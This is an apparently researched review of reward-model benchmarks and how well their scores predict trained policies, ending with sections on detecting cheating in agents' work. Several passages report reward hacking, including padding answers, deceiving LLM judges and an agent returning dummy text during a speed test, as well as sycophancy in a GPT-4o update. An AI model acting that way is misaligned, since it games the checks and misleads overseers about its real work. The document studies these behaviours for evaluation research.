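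Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns part of the score by placing every correct answer above every wrong one. It earns the rest if the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Hypothetical scores of 2.0 for "red", 1.9 for "green" and 0 for "brown" would pass both checks. Scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 would pass only the first, because the two correct answers are too far apart. A policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" every time.

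Unlike the original RewardBench, the Safety domain can't detect a preference for refusing harmless requests. Malik and colleagues combine one response that declines, at least in part, with three that comply, so declining is always the correct choice. Safety scores also vary little among the best reward models. The 21 leading ones score 88 to 97% on Safety, compared with 35 to 66% on precise instructions.

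For the best-of-n test, the team drew 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Each of 113 reward models selected one answer per prompt. The prompts came from seven existing tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. The average RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on these tests, where 1 would mean that the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising line. Accuracy on Factuality was the best single predictor, and accuracy on Maths predicted maths and coding results especially well.

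The study's design helps explain why the correlation is so high. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes any relationship easier to see. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. When it tried stronger language models, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less.

An earlier benchmark built best-of-n selection into the test itself. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, collected over 18,000 preference pairs covering 37 kinds of ordinary request and 12 kinds of harmful one. The responses came from 14 language models, and GPT-4 scored them. The team also arranged responses into lists, each with one winner and at least two losers, and measured

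$$\text{list accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\prod_{j=1}^{P_i}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+}) > r(x_i,y_{ij}^{-})\big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of lists, $P_i$ is the number of losers in list $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the winner $y_i^{+}$ outscores the loser $y_{ij}^{-}$ and 0 otherwise. A reward model fails the whole list if it scores even one loser at or above the winner. If errors were independent, a reward model that ranked 80% of pairs correctly would pass only 51% of lists with three losers.

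| Model used as judge | Helpfulness: pairs → lists | Harmlessness: pairs → lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% → 63.9% | 81.4% → 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% → 70.5% | 76.4% → 51.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% → 60.4% | 79.5% → 67.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% → 53.6% | 66.1% → 29.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness but passed only about half of the harmlessness lists, so a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have missed a large weakness. A failed list doesn't always mean the judge preferred a harmful response, because some items compare two harmless responses of different quality. The harmlessness labels are also less certain than RewardBench's safety labels. When human annotators checked samples from both benchmarks, they agreed with 78% of RMB's harmlessness labels and 89% of RewardBench's safety labels.

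Zhou and colleagues report that RMB scores correlate with best-of-n results on other alignment benchmarks more strongly than RewardBench scores do, and that the lists predict those results better than the pairs do. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher scores on RM-Bench selected better answers to coding and maths problems. It makes sense that these studies agree, because best-of-n depends only on how a reward model ranks the responses of a fixed language model, and a benchmark can measure that fairly directly.

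### Human votes on models trained with DPO

Training changes the policy, so the outcome of training is harder to predict. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies with nine reward models and had members of the public judge the policies. They used the results to test their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses that a program can mark as right or wrong.

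For the training runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen one in a preference pair, and another response, at a random rank, became the rejected one. The team then ran DPO once for each reward model with otherwise identical settings. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes from people who did not know which model had written which answer.

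| Reward model used for training | Arena score (95% interval) | Accuracy on PPE's right-or-wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 61% |
| None (the untrained policy) | 1178 (1168–1187) | Not applicable |
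| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that ranked no higher than the untrained model, and the policy trained with the largest reward model ranked last. The differences are modest. The best policy led the untrained model by 38 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, equivalent to winning about 55% of their decided comparisons.

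Among these nine reward models, a higher rank on RewardBench tended to go with a lower Arena score. RewardBench scores didn't identify the best of these leading models, perhaps partly because developers had tuned some of them to the benchmark. The result doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones, because Frick and colleagues chose popular models that already had high RewardBench scores.

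PPE did better. Accuracy on the human votes was its best predictor, and the team reports an overall correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category on the same nine policies. An unrelated metric would reach 0.77 by chance about once in 130 tries, so the best of so many results probably overstates how well PPE would predict the next experiment. PPE's votes and the final votes also came from the same website, and the correlation for the human votes fell slightly when the team adjusted the final scores for answer style.

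Another reason for caution is that the correlations depend heavily on the two Athene reward models, which took the top two places. For the accuracies in the table, the correlation with the Arena score is about 0.60 for all nine reward models and only 0.29 without the Athene pair. Frick, Li and two other members of the team also helped to create the Athene models, though blind voting makes it unlikely that this affected the Arena scores.

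Frick and colleagues divided the human votes into six categories, such as hard prompts, coding and maths. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena score better than its average or its best categories did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training, which would make the finding particularly important for safety. If so, a developer should prefer a reward model with 70% accuracy in every category to one with 90% in five and 40% in the sixth, although the uneven model has the higher average. None of the six categories was about safety, and the result comes from the same nine policies, so it needs repeating.

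### Training with PPO

PPO keeps sampling new responses, so a reward model has to score text its developers may never have tested. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and measured the average result on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
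| Nine built on Tulu models, trained on suitable prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with poor benchmark scores | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 gave low scores to the very bad reward models, including some deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The worst scored 6.1, and training with it reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Above a moderate level, however, higher benchmark scores did not lead to better policies. A reward model that scored 68.5 led to a PPO result of 59.8, while one that scored 55.5 led to 60.7, the best of all.

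Malik and colleagues don't report a correlation for PPO, but readers can calculate one from their published scores. The result depends almost entirely on which reward models the calculation includes.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 14, without the three poor ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The nine built on Tulu, with suitable prompts | 0.71 | −0.26 |

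A developer choosing from the top of a leaderboard faces the situation in the middle row, since no developer would consider a reward model that scores 6.1. In that row, higher scores went with worse policies, as they did for RewardBench in Frick's experiment. The correlation of −0.26 in the last row means little, because those nine policies finished within 1.2 points of one another.

The PPO figures may also hide overoptimization, because for each reward model the team reports the best version of the policy saved during training, across several settings. Two reward models would look equally good if their policies reached the same peak, even if one policy then stayed there and the other collapsed. A developer with reliable tests of the policy can stop training at the peak, but wouldn't know when to stop to avoid a harm that no test measures.

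RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench would not have predicted PPO performance much better. They ranked the 17 reward models similarly, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between benchmarks, and all of them gave high scores to models that did badly in PPO.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reports that RewardBench scores broadly reflected the quality of its reward models, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to better results on the LLM-judged Arena-Hard test. Susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the model being trained raised its reward by writing longer answers. A 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer length much more stable and gave the best Arena-Hard result.

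Random variation between training runs probably does not fully explain why correlations like these are weak. Shang and colleagues averaged three runs for each combination of reward model and policy in their simulations, and accuracy was still a weak predictor.

### Reward models from a different lineage

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning the specific trained model a reward model starts from. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training.

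Some of the runs allow a close comparison because their reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

| Training data | Starting model | RewardBench 2 score | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu and Skywork preferences | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 60.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork preferences | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.1, 72.6 | 55.8, 54.5 |
| Tulu preferences only | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 58.9, 60.0 | 60.3, 59.5 |
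| Tulu preferences only | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 | 56.4 |

Cells with two figures show two reward models with the same settings. In both comparisons, the Llama version scored higher on the benchmark but produced a worse policy. The gap remained when the team repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty.

The best-of-16 results narrow down the cause. The Llama reward models were better than the others at choosing among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that PPO starts from, so they could rank the policy's early responses well. Either their rankings became worse as the policy changed, or the cause was something other than ranking, possibly the size of the gaps between scores, which affects PPO but not best-of-n. Razin and colleagues' theorem on reward variance shows how a reward model can suit one policy and not another, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure the variance in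 these runs.

They did find that reward models slightly favour text from their own starting model or its relatives. They compared how reward models from different lineages ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama- and Qwen-based ones did, and those two groups likewise favoured their own relatives. This is consistent with Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit some values from their base models. The preference alone doesn't explain the PPO results, because slightly favouring familiar text needn't harm a policy.

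Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the finished model. A developer would use the same training data and settings to train a reward model that starts from the developer's own policy. In the table, moving the Tulu and Skywork recipe from Llama to Tulu lowered the benchmark score by about 4 points but raised the PPO result by 5 or 6. Developers can do this only if the recipe is public, and they still need to test the new reward model because its errors may differ from the original's.

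It is unclear how widely the lineage rule applies. Malik and colleagues used one starting policy and three reward models from another lineage, all with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units). In Frick's DPO experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward placed third even though it came from a different model family than the Llama policy, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B brought no improvement. DPO may be less sensitive to lineage because its training responses all come from the starting policy. When the lineages differ, it seems reasonable to do a trial run rather than assume the reward model will fail.

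### Checking a judge's reasons

The explanation that a generative reward model writes gives a benchmark something to check besides the verdict. A judge might correctly prefer a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. *R-Align* calls this spurious correctness and measures it by comparing a judge's reasons with reference reasons for the same verdict. Its fidelity score counts an item as correct only if the verdict and the reasons both match:

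$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons}).$$

The study began with two judges that had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. RRM-32B reached 74.7% and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. Qwen3-8B improved when trained through PPO with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. RRM-32B had given wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, so their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%, respectively.

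The team then correlated both measures with PPO results across all its judges, apparently seven. Fidelity correlated with the policy's average result at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B. Among the six other judges, for which the study gives full results, accuracy predicts the policy's result far better than it does across the full set.

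| Benchmark | Accuracy: all judges | Accuracy: without RRM-32B | Fidelity: all judges | Fidelity: without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts the trained model's performance better than accuracy does on all three benchmarks, but six closely related judges are too few and too similar to measure how much better. The most useful evidence is that RRM-32B, the judge a developer would most want to avoid, could be identified as a poor choice from its fidelity but not from its accuracy.

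An experiment supports the same idea more directly. The team trained judges in two ways, rewarding either correct verdicts alone or correct verdicts with matching reasons. The two 8-billion-parameter judges had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but the policy trained with the second judge averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the first. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with the second judge again scored higher, averaging 61.7 compared with 59.4. Training on verdicts alone had made the larger judge more accurate but had also raised its share of wrong reasons from 40% to 47%.

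The method depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference reasons and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. Gemini's decisions agreed well with human ones on 53 items, but a judge that reasons like Gemini may still have an advantage. Good reasons can also differ from the reference reasons. A judge's written explanation may not reflect what determined its verdict, and comparing texts can't detect this.

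The policies improved mainly at conversation. With the best judge, the score on Arena-Hard-V2 rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while the score on a 2025 maths competition went from 67.6 to 67.2. An LLM judge also grades Arena-Hard-V2, and an earlier simulation produced a policy that had learned to deceive such judges, so part of the gain could be another form of reward hacking. The team penalized responses much longer than a reference answer, which should have limited padding, the most obvious trick.

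### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good answers to the same question, only one of which meets the user's stated needs. The best reward model or judge tested scored about 76% in its strongest subject area.

They then used six scalar reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO without a KL penalty. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and a larger Qwen model judged how well the policy's answers met the users' needs. The table shows averages over the three subject areas. The policy scored 0.136 before training.

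| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both were higher than for two older tests of personal preference, but they are still weak, and with six reward models they can't be distinguished from zero. The smallest InternLM2 model did little better than chance on the benchmark, yet came second in both uses. Without it, the PPO correlation would be 0.90. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by pointing to the roughly 1,000 pairs in each subject area. That many pairs makes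 each accuracy figure precise, but the correlations still rest on only six reward models.

The PPO results also show that a seemingly adequate reward model can fail badly without a KL penalty. Training with InternLM2-20B, which had 66% accuracy, raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.214 but lowered its score on society and culture from 0.138 to 0.009, a drop that an average over subjects would partly hide.

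### Whether the studies measured safety

The correlations cover several uses of reward models and several kinds of outcome.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests of general skills | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average of nine tasks | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three poor models |
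| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Blind human votes | 0.77 for PPE, negative for RewardBench |
| *R-Align* | About 7 | PPO | Eight tests of reasoning, coding and conversation | 0.22–0.38 for verdicts, 0.92–0.96 with reasons |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 and PPO | Fit to users' needs | 0.26 and 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Score from another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

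None of these studies reports a separate safety result for the policies it trained. Frick and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove harmful conversations from the data behind PPE, and they removed unsafe prompts from the training set. They measured user preference, which can conflict with safety. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well with users in a trial before launch, so a reward model that encouraged flattery might have risen in this ranking.

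The seven tests used to calculate the 0.87 correlation contain no harmful requests. Malik and colleagues don't name the nine tasks in their PPO average. Even if one of them measured safety, it would make up only a ninth of that average, which could rise while the policy became much less safe. RewardBench 2's Safety score may well predict whether a trained policy refuses dangerous requests, but these experiments didn't test whether it does.

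The closest evidence is Pan and colleagues' experiment, in which some reward models fit clean safety labels better and the policies trained with them were safer, but these reward models differed only in how they handled label errors. A developer choosing from a leaderboard compares reward models that differ in starting model, size and training data, and such differences made benchmark scores misleading in PPO.

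## Flaws in the benchmarks, and tests for newer kinds of reward

Leaderboards also have a more basic weakness in their test items. A reward model may have trained on some of them, and some of the answers counted as correct are wrong or open to dispute. A few bad items matter little when one reward model scores 60% and another 90%, but they can change the order of the leading models, which are often only a point or two apart.

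### Test items in the training data

In 2024, Skywork released a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 93.8%. Lambert then reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that many prompts in the model's training data matched prompts in the benchmark. Most of the matching prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset of prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated from an empty chat template. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that Llama reproduced them.

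The search counted any shared run of seven or more words as a match. It found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 items: 530 in maths and code, 65 in safety and 78 in chat. Some of these are probably stock phrases, but one matching prompt set up a version of Twenty Questions about the user's personality, which two writers are unlikely to have invented independently.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the corrected release, which left out the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra. This cut the number of matching prompts in the training data from 5,402 to 445. After retraining, the larger reward model's score rose from 93.8% to 94.3% and the smaller one's from 92.5% to 93.1%, so the overlap had not inflated the scores. A likely reason is that a reward model learns which response is better, and Magpie Ultra's responses and labels came from other models, so seeing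 the prompt didn't reveal RewardBench's answer. Other popular training sets also overlap with RewardBench. Preference 700K, for example, contains 15,349 matching prompts.

Searching for shared words misses paraphrased test items. Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) looked for a different sign of overfitting in Skywork's next series, which had just been presented in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The series' best model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, which consists of hard questions with objectively right and wrong answers. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions include an instruction to write the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which response is correct.

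| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, corrected data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The top model lost 21 questions and fell behind the model most closely related to it. Wang treats this as a sign of possible overfitting, not proof, and the test is small. Liu and colleagues had removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check found no more copies. But they didn't release the training data, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Wang suggests benchmarks with secret test items, which would be harder to train on, though outsiders couldn't check the labels.

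### High scores and whether they carry over

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) said RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because top scores had passed 95%. It recommended RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where the best reward model then scored 64.3%. Two months later, Skywork's top model reached 96.0% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on JudgeBench.

Scores this high are hard to interpret if some labels are wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a reward model that made no mistakes would score 97%. One that scored 98% would have to agree with at least a third of the wrong labels.

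RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it. Malik and colleagues also found a hint that developers had tuned their reward models to the first version. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the ones Malik's team had trained. Outside developers could choose data and settings that raised their RewardBench scores, and those gains might not carry over to new items. But scores for the team's own models may have agreed more closely just because the models were similar, as the team trained them with one method and a few datasets.

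Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Across the 24 earlier scalar reward models in their results, RewardBench scores correlate at 0.87 with RewardBench 2, 0.39 with RM-Bench and only 0.05 with RMB. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranks third of the 24 on RewardBench but last on RMB and on PPE's human votes.

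The figure of 0.87 suggests that tuning to the first RewardBench did not badly distort its rankings, at least as RewardBench 2 measures quality. But the two benchmarks share much of their design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with RMB would have been. The leaderboard was also less varied than its length suggested, because 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

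An old benchmark can still reveal faults. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested how changes such as added length affect reward models, and found more weaknesses with RewardBench's chat items than with RM-Bench's. New benchmarks have been slow to come into use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still relies on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, all from 2024 or 2025.

AI agents may eventually write fresh tests faster than people can, but they still need help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0% on the benchmark Muse Spark built alone, so it was already saturated. With detailed human instructions and a chosen set of sources, Muse Spark built a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9%. Separate LLM judges had to check each draft, because a low score can result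 from a broken task rather than a hard one.

### Wrong labels

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong labels with a method from educational testing. In its standard form, item response theory models the chance that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ shows how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If $a_i$ is negative, strong models disagree with the label more often than weak ones do, so the label itself is suspect.

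Of the items the audit flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One flagged RM-Bench chat item had a plainly wrong reference answer. Wrong labels also provide a test for contamination, because a good reward model should not agree with them. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the detected errors, compared with 38% for its peers. According to the audit, this is consistent with contamination or with tuning to particular benchmarks.

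Suspicious test pairs are easier to find than to confirm as errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, and flagged 450 as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of these as errors. When models from three companies checked the pairs, all three gave the same verdict only 48% of the time. The number of confirmed errors fell to 118 if two models had to agree and 38 if all three did.

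A reward model trained on meaningless labels could still do better than guessing on a test set where the better answer is usually longer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapping half the labels removed all their information, but the resulting reward model still tended to score longer answers higher.

### Labels and prompts from other models and tests

Language models supply some of the labels that benchmarks treat as correct. GPT-4 chose the better response for part of RewardBench's Chat Hard set. *HelpSteer3-Preference* argues that this favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. For the Factuality items in RewardBench 2, two language models judged each response separately, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only if both agreed, then checked a sample by hand. Requiring agreement removes many errors, but not those both models make, and it may also remove the hardest cases.

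Some responses in RewardBench 2 come from models told to insert subtle factual errors. Frick and colleagues object that deliberate errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes in training, so PPE uses natural responses with human votes or checkable answers.

RM-Bench removed the shortcut of recognizing which model wrote a response, but other preference data can still allow it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on 25 different subsets of each of two human preference datasets, then compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the identity of the model behind each response was the best predictor of the reward model's behaviour. This shortcut would raise a reward model's score on a test set drawn from the same source, but it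 would stop working when one policy writes all the responses.

Many benchmarks also reuse prompts from the tests that developers later use to measure a trained policy. PPE, for example, takes maths problems from MATH and coding problems from MBPP. A reward model that has seen solutions to MATH problems may do well on PPE and also pick good MATH answers in best-of-n sampling. Part of the correlation between the two results would then come from shared questions, making the benchmark seem more predictive than it is. Malik and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their prompts for overlap with 20 common tests. RewardBench and RM-Bench both take safety prompts from XSTest, so a good safety result on one adds little evidence to a good result on the other.

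### Who decides what is safe

Safety labels, unlike those for maths answers, depend on a policy about what a model should refuse. *Patterning in Practice* reports that refusal is correct for 284 of RM-Bench's safety prompts and a helpful answer is correct for 157. These prompts are meant to be clear cases, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. RewardBench 2 covers less obvious requests, and Malik and colleagues took a conservative approach where users might disagree about what a model should do.

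One developer may want its model to answer questions about safe doses of a recreational drug with warnings, while another may want it to decline. If 36 of the 450 Safety items in RewardBench 2 were disputes of this kind and the labels always favoured refusal, a reward model that followed the first developer's policy perfectly would score 92%, about the same as many leading models. A gap between two of those models could therefore reflect different policies rather than different levels of safety. A developer can avoid this by relabelling the disputed items according to its own rules and reporting them separately.

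Ordinary users' preferences are an incomplete standard for judging reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied heavily on whether a response complied with the request, because people usually prefer responses that do. A reward model that predicts users' preferences well may therefore favour answering when a safety benchmark counts refusal as correct. Averaging across users can also hide differences between groups. In the second dataset, the reward models did much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Most of these people had joined in a separate recruitment round, so education may not be the cause.

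Training on safety data can also reduce performance in other areas. When Skywork's team added a set of adversarial safety pairs to the training data for its first series, general performance fell by more than safety improved. The team then kept only the safety pairs that an earlier version of the reward model had ranked correctly. This improved safety scores with almost no loss in other areas, but it left out the adversarial pairs that the earlier version had ranked incorrectly.

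### Automatic tests and LLM judges make mistakes too

Much training now uses automatic tests, rubrics and LLM judges. DeepSeek, for example, no longer has a scalar reward model to test on RewardBench. For maths and code, it is largely true that this shift makes reward-model benchmarks less important, since a program can check many answers directly.

It is weaker for LLM judges, because they can be tested on the same benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on Maths, compared with 77.6% for the best scalar model on the leaderboard. On Safety, it scored 88.1%, compared with 96.7% for the same scalar model. Disputed labels may explain some of the Safety gap, but a developer who planned to use Gemini as a safety judge would want to look at the items it missed.

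Automatic tests also contain errors. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Frontier models could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the work, after seeing only the task description. The team fixes such tests with three LLM agents. One tries to cheat, another patches the test to block the cheat, and the third confirms that an honest solution still passes. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), a post about a planned auditing project, reports that two thirds of the training environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 leaked information through their code history.

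*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used in training with the model's own most common wrong answer. Training was often robust to these errors, but the effect depended on the model and the subject. When Llama trained on maths problems with badly corrupted answers, it learned the wrong answers. Its reward therefore rose almost as fast as it did with correct answers, and developers who watched only the reward would not have noticed the problem.

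### Finding cheating in agents' work

When an agent works for hours, the final result may not show whether it cheated, so the grader has to read the record of what the agent did. In programming tasks, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an LLM judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that adding hidden tests helped only a little.

Longer records are harder to check. HackBench, which Li and colleagues at Meta released on 30 October 2026, is the most demanding current test of this skill. It contains 169 records of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. The typical record is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat. In one example, an agent that had to speed up a language model returned dummy text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

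Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the records contain cheating that occurred naturally. For the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands into honest records and changed the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the models' disagreements.

The judge must list the exact commands that cheat. Precision is the share of listed commands that really are cheats, and recall is the share of the cheats that the judge lists. The F1 score combines them:

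$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a record has two cheating commands and the judge lists four commands, including one of the two, precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 33%. Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each record and average the results. Claude Opus 5 did best with 64.88, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.47. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost as many of the cheats as Claude Opus 5, but with more false alarms, and scored 52.99. GLM-5.2 came last with 32.33.

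HackBench is stricter than training requires because a judge must identify which command was the cheat, while a developer can withhold the reward from a whole run without knowing this. It is more lenient in another way. Every record contains cheating, so the test doesn't measure how often a judge would accuse an agent that had worked honestly. Li and colleagues did not train policies with these judges or test whether a higher score leads to a safer model.

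*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), also from October, does include honest work. It merges parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows, about 72% of them multiple-choice questions. The team tested six fairly cheap models as detectors on 5,021 written responses and agent records from six of those datasets. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random example of cheating as more suspicious than a random honest one, so it works like pairwise accuracy. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.962.

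The detectors' average scores hide weaker results on agents' work. For the four strongest detectors with results on all six sources, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on the two sources with multi-step tool use than on the other four, and the share of cheating they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Those two sources also differ in their tasks and kinds of cheating, so the length of the records may not be the cause. Quan and colleagues left out records longer than 32,000 tokens, a limit that would exclude most of HackBench.

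Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest responses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training runs involve cheating and the detector catches 90 of them. At that rate, it would also flag about 350 honest runs, so about four in five penalties would go to honest agents.

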